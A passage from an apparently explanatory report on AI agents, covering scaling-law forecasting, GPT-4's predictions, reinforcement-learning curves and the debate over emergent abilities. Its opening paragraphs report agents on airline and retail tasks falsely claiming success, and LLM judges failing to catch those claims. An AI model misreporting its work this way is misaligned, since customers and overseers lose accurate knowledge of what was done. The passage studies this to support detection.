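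Such false claims made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks. Since the agents failed about 22% of these tasks, roughly one conversation in ten ended with a false claim. The share of failures that involved a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking. If some of the benchmark's answer keys are wrong, as many of tau-bench's airline keys were, some of these claims may have been true.

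In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. This may be because the simulated customer can also check the state of the system and could discover a false claim during the conversation. But telecom is the only domain in the benchmark where the customer can do this, and other differences between the tasks could explain the low rate.

Asking another language model to read the conversation is not a reliable way to detect an agent's false claims of success. Advani tried five such judges with several kinds of instructions, and none had an AUROC above 0.65 at separating false claims from real successes. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A much simpler classifier that counts words and pairs of words reached 0.83 on unseen tasks. If a company checked the 10% of conversations that this classifier rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false claims,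 compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The classifier also did much worse when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so it needs examples from each new domain.

When an agent's task should produce a database record, checking the record is better than relying on the agent's message. An ordinary refund page can also show a customer that a payment went through when it didn't, but a programmer can read the code to see what triggers the message and make it depend on the payment. A programmer could also have an agent's scaffold look up the refund before passing on the agent's message. A few lines of code can check a refund or a booking, but nobody can write such a check for a research report, so the user has to rely on the agent's confidence or read the sources.

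## Can developers forecast a model's abilities before training it?

Developers can forecast quite accurately how well a new model will predict text, even when extrapolating from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computation. Forecasts of its scores on particular tasks are much less reliable. An agent's abilities also depend on later training and its scaffold, which most of these forecasts leave out.

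Before training a large model, a developer decides its size, its training data and how much computation to use, but does not decide what it will be able to do the way a programmer decides what a conventional program will do.

### From small models to a forecast

To forecast a model's score on a task, developers usually train a series of small models, fit a formula that relates the models' size and training data to their loss, work out how loss relates to the task score, and extend both curves to the planned model.

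Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss.

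A formula fitted to such results is called a scaling law. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, the most widely used one is a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

*L* is the loss, *N* is the model's number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. *A* and α describe how the loss falls as the model grows, and *B* and β do the same for the data. The developer estimates these five constants from the small models. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs a hundred times as many operations.

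As an example with invented numbers, suppose that *E* is 1.7, *A* is 201, *B* is 494, and both exponents are 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, making both the model and its data ten times larger roughly halves the part of the loss above 1.7. The developer has trained the first three models in the table and wants to forecast the fourth.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Loss | Task score |
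|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 1 | 4.9 | 26% |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 100 | 3.3 | 32% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 10,000 | 2.5 | 41% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 100 million | 1.9 (forecast) | 55% (forecast) |

The loss fell by 1.6 and then by 0.8. If the drops keep halving, the next two tenfold steps should lower it by 0.4 and 0.2, to 1.9. The developer can then convert loss to a score, because the three known scores fit 25 + 200 × exp(−L), where L is the loss and 25% is the expected score from guessing on four-option questions. At a loss of 1.9, this gives 55%.

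### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains probably the best-known forecasts of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which wasn't in the training data, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The formula's only input was the amount of computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

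OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, using smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the one group that OpenAI's report plots and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

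The formula uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined for a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. Such a forecast can predict how much more often a model will solve problems that smaller models occasionally solve, but not when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller ones fail every time. A developer deciding on safeguards may care most about problems of the second kind.

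GPT-4 also reversed one trend. In a task named Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of whether it paid off. Larger models had been doing worse at it than smaller ones. GPT-4 did well, although anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected it to do even worse.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies OpenAI's approach to repeated attempts. With *C* for the computation used in pretraining, its formula is

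−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α,

where all three constants depend on *k*, the number of attempts. Researchers can thus choose a *k* that makes the trend easier to predict. But the most predictable *k* may not be the one that matters to a user.

### Which tasks follow a trend

OpenAI chose problems on which a forecast was possible. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues to see how common such problems are. They sorted the tasks by how the score changed as the models' loss improved. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation like the one in the example above. The other 28 tasks fell into five irregular patterns.

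| Pattern | What happens to the score as models improve at predicting text |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises along a line that one can extend |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Non-monotonic | It changes direction, for example by falling and then rising |
| Noisy | It tends to improve, but individual models are far from the trend |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then rises sharply |

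Researchers disagree about how many of the sharp rises in performance result from the scoring method. The other irregular patterns also make forecasting harder, because a developer who sees only the first half of a curve that changes direction will extend it the wrong way.

A model's average score across many tasks is easier to predict than its score on one task, because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel out. This is why the 39% figure is consistent with the claim by Gadre and colleagues that single tasks can be difficult to predict but that combining dozens of benchmarks gives a clearer trend.

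The relationship between loss and test performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different data, developers need to measure loss on the same text, called a validation set. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the validation set reversed which training data looked better.

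A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. A C4 model that matches a RedPajama model at predicting code is probably the stronger model overall, so it does better on tests of ordinary English. If so, the result of the comparison depends more on the choice of validation text than on the models' abilities.

Small differences in set-up can have a similar effect. A second study, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, included ten of the same tasks and found a different trend in three of them. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was non-monotonic in the study that used fewer answer options and linear in the other. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

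The BoolQ case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might become predictable with better experiments, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. The 39% is the share of tasks in one collection that a line fits well, so it doesn't measure how far off a typical forecast is. But the tasks were well known and the training data was ordinary, so a developer can't assume without checking that a new task will follow a line.

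### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Part of the irregularity comes from how a benchmark turns probabilities into a score. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. If it gives each wrong answer 20%, the correct answer ranks first and the model scores a point. If it instead gives one wrong answer 60%, it scores nothing, even though its loss on the correct answer is the same.

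*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely a model's result correlated with the computation used to train it. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when that probability was divided by the total for all the listed options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

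To forecast accuracy, developers therefore also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers. These usually rise with more training, as the model learns which answers are plausible, but for a given probability of the correct answer they can differ by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong answers affects accuracy only if one of them is close to becoming more probable than the right one.

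This explanation doesn't apply directly to agents, because they rarely answer multiple-choice questions. But their tasks are also scored by a threshold. A repair that makes nine of ten failing tests pass usually counts as a failure, so an agent can improve for some time before its score rises.

### Models with equal loss

The case for forecasting from loss is stronger than these results suggest. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of models saved during training. They changed one thing at a time, such as model size, training settings or architecture, and measured how loss on general text related to loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Most changes hardly affected the relation, but changing the training data shifted it substantially.

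For example, they trained Llama, which has the design most language models use, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently, on the same web pages from C4. With about 420 million parameters each, the two models had average losses of 3.58 and 3.61 on general text, and losses of 4.78 and 4.75 on the benchmark answers. A Mamba model of the same size trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, had almost the same loss on general text (3.63) but a much lower loss on the answers (3.88).

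A developer who keeps the training data fixed can therefore use loss to compare two designs, even without knowing what either model will be able to do. Accuracy is still hard to predict, however. One of the Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the answers followed the curve as closely as on other tests. Companies also change their training data between models, and the relation shifts when they do.

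### Careful tuning and fragile extrapolation

Forecasts can also fail because the developer trained the small models badly. Every training run has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. In a 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of hyperparameters, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters.

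Testing 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size revealed no scaling law. Testing 64 revealed an imprecise one, and testing 256 revealed an accurate one. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is practical because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Some of the scaling laws that earlier researchers failed to find in small models probably did exist.

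But a curve can fit the data well and still forecast poorly far beyond it. In the invented example, suppose that poor settings had left the third model with a loss of 2.6 instead of 2.5. The loss would then have fallen by 1.6 and then 0.7, and a developer who continued the pattern would forecast 2.16 for the largest model, not 1.9. With the same conversion to a score, the forecast score drops from 55% to 48%, because the small error in the third model's loss raises the estimate of the irreducible loss.

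Lourie and colleagues found this with real models when they estimated the scaling law several times, each time from a separate sample of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely. They also compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal numbers. The older design would eventually overtake the newer one if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if both had the same. The data from small models weren't enough to tell which assumption was right.

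The GPT-4 forecast succeeded when extrapolating over a factor of 10,000, a much wider range than these tests covered. OpenAI had more computation and had designed its training methods to behave consistently at different sizes. But the company chose what to publish, so this one success doesn't show how often such forecasts succeed.

### Learning to forecast from past training runs

Developers can also train a neural network to recognise how scores develop, instead of choosing a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such a network, NeuNeu, on 144 public training runs with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts the scores later in a run from the scores so far and the probabilities that the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of text.

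On new runs, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula. The formula had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the model's true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned from models of at most 1 billion. Its average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 on BoolQ, not much better than the 7.0 from always predicting the average score from past runs.

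NeuNeu also predicts a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time. The range contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so a developer can tell which forecasts to trust.

However, NeuNeu needs data from the first 20% of a run to predict the rest. It can help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not whether to start one. Most of its advantage came from using how scores had changed earlier in the run, which isn't available before training. Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks where the model chooses among given answers, and they warn that tasks where the model has to write something may behave differently.

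### What happens after pretraining

All the forecasts so far concern pretraining. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the later training that made it a helpful assistant. A good forecast of the pretrained model's results on those questions would therefore have been nearly enough to forecast the final model's results.

A forecast of what pretraining will produce wouldn't be enough for an agent, because developers now follow pretraining with much more reinforcement learning than they used to. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) credit reinforcement learning with many of the most important abilities of today's models,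 including long reasoning and acting as agents. They note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on it for o3 as for o1.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, tools and token budget. A better scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, so even a perfect forecast of the model itself would not have been enough to predict the agent's score closely. A developer can choose a scaffold in advance and forecast the score with it, but users may build a better one after the model's release. The pretraining studies above tested models on questions and short programs, and none forecast how well an agent would use tools over many steps.

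### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues tried to make reinforcement learning as predictable as pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor) and found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

*R(C)* is the success rate after an amount of computation *C*, and *R₀* is the rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *C_mid* is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. These constants are unrelated to the *A* and *B* in the scaling law for loss. With invented values of 20% for *R₀*, 60% for *A*, 10,000 GPU-hours for *C_mid* and 1 for *B*, the success rate would be 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000.

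In the main test, researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, then extended it to 100,000. The model's later results followed the curve closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted results up to 45,000. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers this work, reports that the larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. When the researchers trained a model on mathematics and code together, its performance in each subject still followed an S-shaped curve.

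The curve helps a developer choose between training methods, because one that leads after a short run can have a lower ceiling. But it applies only while the method stays the same. For example, using higher numerical precision for one calculation near the end of the network raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods also became unstable in longer runs, which a curve fitted to their early progress would not predict.

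These forecasts extend a training run already under way by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 extrapolated from other models by a factor of at least 1,000. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and each had an answer that a program could check, but a coding agent will meet code and requests that differ from those in its training.

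A model's progress on one kind of task is a poor guide to its progress on others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one got better while the other got worse. The researchers also fitted curves to predict results later in training, and found that the predictions' reliability depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

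Even within one subject, a model can lose some abilities while its success rate rises. In mathematics, training usually raised the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, both figures rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024 attempts.

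Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's written solutions. On one programming problem, the model used three different methods across 16 solutions before training, but only one across 16 solutions afterwards. The model becomes more reliable when that method works, but it may stop solving problems that need one of the abandoned methods. The curve for first-attempt success won't show which problems those are.

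## Do new abilities appear without warning?

Some abilities appear in new models without anyone predicting them. But many of the sudden jumps on published graphs come from the way researchers scored the answers, and a finer measure would have shown steady improvement. Researchers can sometimes detect an ability early by sampling a great many answers or by training smaller models on the task. The main tests of these methods used questions with a single answer, so they provide little evidence about agents.

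### An ability that only larger models have

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would therefore not have predicted it.

One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was to blame and suggested a different one, but a new design turned out not to be necessary. Google's PaLM failed the test with 62 billion parameters but did clearly better than guessing with 540 billion. Google had no PaLM model between these two sizes, so we can't tell whether the score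 jumped or rose steadily.

The size at which an ability appears also differs between families of models. On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did until it had 68 billion. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which PaLM did better than guessing with 62 billion parameters, while much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. PaLM's better training data may explain the difference. A developer therefore can't assume that its model will learn to add at the same size as another company's.

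### Sharp, unpredicted and untrained

People often confuse three claims about emergent abilities: that the score rises sharply, that nobody predicted the rise, and that nobody trained the model for the task. Each can be true without the others. A sudden change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. An ability can also improve gradually from model to model and still surprise the models' developers if they never test for it.

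The claim that nobody trained for an ability is the hardest to check. Wei and colleagues point out that the tasks they discuss were not explicitly part of pretraining, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also distinguishes abilities that were directly trained from those that weren't. But pretraining data is so large that it may well contain many worked arithmetic problems. For agents, the claim is often false, because developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code and use tools. Developers expect these abilities to improve, though they may not know when a model will become good enough to be useful or dangerous.

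A developer preparing safeguards mainly needs to know whether a sharp rise in ability could have been predicted, because the rise is a problem for the developer only if it is unexpected.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many jumps come from the scoring. The paper starts from the chance that a model gets a single token right, which rises smoothly as models grow because the loss falls smoothly. But many benchmarks give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^10.

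| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When *p* rises from 50% to 70%, the model makes two fewer mistakes in every ten tokens, but its score rises by less than 3 percentage points, so on a graph it would seem not to have improved. When *p* rises from 80% to 95%, the model makes only 1.5 fewer mistakes in every ten tokens, but its score rises from 11% to 60%.

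Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the result had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models sometimes got the whole answer right. These models' scores had looked like zero only because the original tests had too few questions to detect such low success rates.

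"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests of language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there involved one of two scoring rules, both of which give either a full point or nothing. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other requires the correct option to be the model's most probable choice. Most of BIG-Bench's 39 scoring rules showed no jumps. The tasks, scoring rules and model families can be combined in tens of thousands of ways, and a few combinations will show a jump by chance.

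The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. They trained networks of increasing size to recognise handwritten characters, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. When they gave a point only if a network recognised several images in a row, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the same kind of network.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities come from the analysis, but they don't claim that language models can't have such abilities. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it was incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss was improving while their scores were still close to what guessing would get. But they couldn't predict from the loss at what model size the scores would start to rise.

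### Chains of steps in an agent

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must get a series of steps right. Suppose a repair takes 40 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the repair only 13% of the time. If a new model raises the accuracy on each step to 99%, the agent will complete the repair 67% of the time. A user would see an agent that used to fail at most repairs now complete most of them, although its accuracy on each step rose by only four percentage points.

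This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent can't correct them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that even mistakes in tokens aren't independent. An agent's mistakes tend to cluster, because some tasks are much harder than others and because one mistake often leads to the next. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its ten-step tasks and has a 60% chance of getting each step right on the other half. It gets 80% of steps right on average, so the formula gives a success rate of 11%. The real rate is about 50%, because the agent completes all of the first half and almost none of the second.

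Agents can also recover from mistakes. The agent that repaired scikit-rf first looked for tests in a directory that had none, then looked elsewhere. Recovery and clustering both make the success rate higher than the formula predicts, and the rise between models is usually less steep. But if a task includes one step that needs a skill the model lacks entirely, the agent will fail every time, however good it is at the other steps. It will start to succeed as soon as a new model has the skill.

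### When a smooth measure gives a warning

When a score jumps suddenly, a related measure that improves smoothly is useful for forecasting the jump only if someone knows about the measure beforehand and can convert it into the score that matters. Both are easy for sums, since anyone can count wrong digits and the number of digits in the answer is known, but neither is easy for many tasks that concern developers and regulators. For example, a regulator who worries about agents breaking into computer systems needs to know when a complete attack will succeed, and can't tell that from a rise in the share of correct commands.

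Suppose a developer's last three models got 70%, 75% and 80% of the steps in a task right, and the developer correctly forecasts 85% for the next one. The formula gives a success rate of 20% if the task has ten steps that must not fail, and 0.15% if it has 40. So the developer can predict the smooth measure correctly and still not know whether the agent will be able to do the task.

Choosing the right measure is also much easier after a score has jumped, because a researcher can then try one after another until the curve looks smooth. A developer has to choose one in advance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, add that the score that matters most in practice may itself have a threshold. For example, a customer receives no money from a refund that is only nearly processed.

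### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain even when researchers use a finer measure. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' loss with their scores on 12 benchmarks and found that models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

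On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues therefore propose to define an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have.

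To test the argument that the scoring creates such jumps, the researchers measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. Unlike an all-or-nothing score, this probability can change gradually, but it too stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, the measure on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The score for a question is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain that this can happen even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average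 score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues read the LaMDA graphs as showing that only the largest model did better than giving every option the same probability, though this reading depends on an assumption about how the scores were calculated.

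This is a good reply to the Brier score evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. The researchers tried the finer measures only on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. There, a model has to learn to answer with a letter before it can show what it knows, so part of the jump may come from learning the format. The GSM8K problems need several steps of reasoning and were scored only by the final answer, so we should expect a jump there if the metric argument is right.

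The threshold of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning level either, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Another developer would have to find its own threshold by comparing models on both sides of it, and the models past the threshold would already have the ability.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Chance in training may explain some sudden jumps in ability. A number called a seed determines the random starting values of a model's parameters and the order of its training data. Developers of large models can usually afford only one run per size, which doesn't show how much the results depend on the seed. To study this variation, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

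In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models of each size, changing only the random seed. The smallest models always failed. At intermediate sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

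Suppose that at five increasing model sizes, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of training runs produce a model with a given ability. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see the two smallest fail and the two largest succeed, while the middle one could go either way. The graph will then show a sudden jump, and another developer who repeats the experiment may find it at a different size. The best possible forecast for a single new model would be a probability, such as an 80% chance that it will have the ability.

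The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring rule didn't create them. The researchers also found that success became possible quite suddenly, once models had three layers or a certain width, but most runs still failed at that size. Someone who trained only one model of that size would probably conclude that it was too small to learn the task.

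Results split even more clearly on a test of English grammar, in which models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both a correct rule based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. The test used sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Most of the 80 runs with six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

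Repeating the full training of a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took an existing Alibaba model, Qwen2.5, replaced some of its last parameters with random ones and trained it further on news articles and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of this data, the version with 0.5 billion parameters again produced two groups of runs. One group scored near 0% because it didn't give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher in every run. The ability that appeared was therefore mainly answering in the right format, which is very different from an agent's work.

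The models' overall training loss showed no such split. It varied only slightly between runs, so a developer watching it couldn't have told which models would succeed.

A model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one, may give a better warning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models, using ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly, and at random, when a model learned certain attention patterns.

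In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to use such a precursor to forecast when an ability would appear in each training run of small models. Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs in one and 9 of 10 in the other. In a made-up language designed to make the rule fail, the precursor alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model couldn't acquire the ability, while a rule that combined several signs gave none. These results are promising, but they come from one researcher's preprint. The method also requires knowing which precursor belongs to which ability, and nobody has a list of precursors for what agents do.

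### Sampling until something succeeds

A benchmark score of zero can hide a small but growing success rate. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If the next two models solve it once in 1,000 and once in 100 attempts, someone who measured these rates would have good reason to expect the model after them to solve it about once in ten. Someone who tried each model only a few times would probably see no successes before that model.

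*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced a method called PassUntil for measuring such rates. A program checks each answer as soon as the model produces it and stops once a set number, usually one or two, have passed. The success rate is roughly the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. Easy problems need few attempts, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 could use only problems that every smaller model had solved at least once, and this kind of sampling lets forecasts use more problems.

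The method needs a reliable automatic check and a task on which lucky guesses are rare. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model without the ability being tested will soon pass one by guessing. The estimate is also rough when there are only one or two passes.

Agents' tasks often meet these conditions, but each attempt costs far more. Ge and colleagues give a cost of $350 to $500 for a full run of SWE-bench Verified, or about $0.70 to $1 for one attempt at one task. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, getting two successes would take about 20,000 attempts and cost $14,000 to $20,000 for that task alone. A developer could afford this for a few especially dangerous abilities, but not for everything an agent might learn to do.

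If an agent fails every trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its success rate, but there is no trend to extrapolate. The rate can also stay at zero until the model learns a missing skill, in which case running more trials gives no warning.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

Snell and colleagues developed a method for tasks on which no available model does better than guessing yet. They fine-tune the models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to do better than guessing at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples makes it appear in even weaker models.

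With invented numbers, suppose that models fine-tuned on 4,800 examples begin to improve when their loss falls to 2.3. With 1,200 examples they begin at 2.2, and with 300 at 2.1. Each time the number of examples is divided by four, the threshold falls by 0.1. Three more such steps lead to about five examples, as many as one might put in a prompt, and to a threshold of 1.8. The forecast is then that a model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning once its loss reaches 1.8. The formula that the researchers actually use allows for a curve:

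E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where *E* is the loss at which improvement begins, *D* is the number of examples, and *k*, α and *C* are constants estimated from the fine-tuned models.

The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. They fitted the formula to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold.

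They then left out the strongest of the small models to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU and GSM8K, forecasts succeeded using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear (4.3 and 3.9 times less). The models used 2.3 times less on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. Even on GSM8K, one forecast failed although another based on weaker models had succeeded.

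A factor of four in computation is little warning, because a model with twice the parameters and twice the data needs about four times the computation. A developer could therefore pass the threshold with its next model. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, which spanned a factor of 1,000 in computation but concerned tasks on which smaller models already had some success.

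In a harder test, the researchers used Meta's LLaMA 2 models and APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Even the version with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of the problems in one attempt. The method predicted the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this forecast because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

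The method also requires examples of the task, and so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought of.

### What this means for agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with a single answer, such as a sum, a multiple-choice question or a short program. Van Duijn and colleagues write about agents, but they also explain emergence by citing Wei and Schaeffer, and they give examples such as multi-step reasoning and translation. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) studies agents, but uses "emergent" for coordination within a group, not for abilities that appear as models grow.

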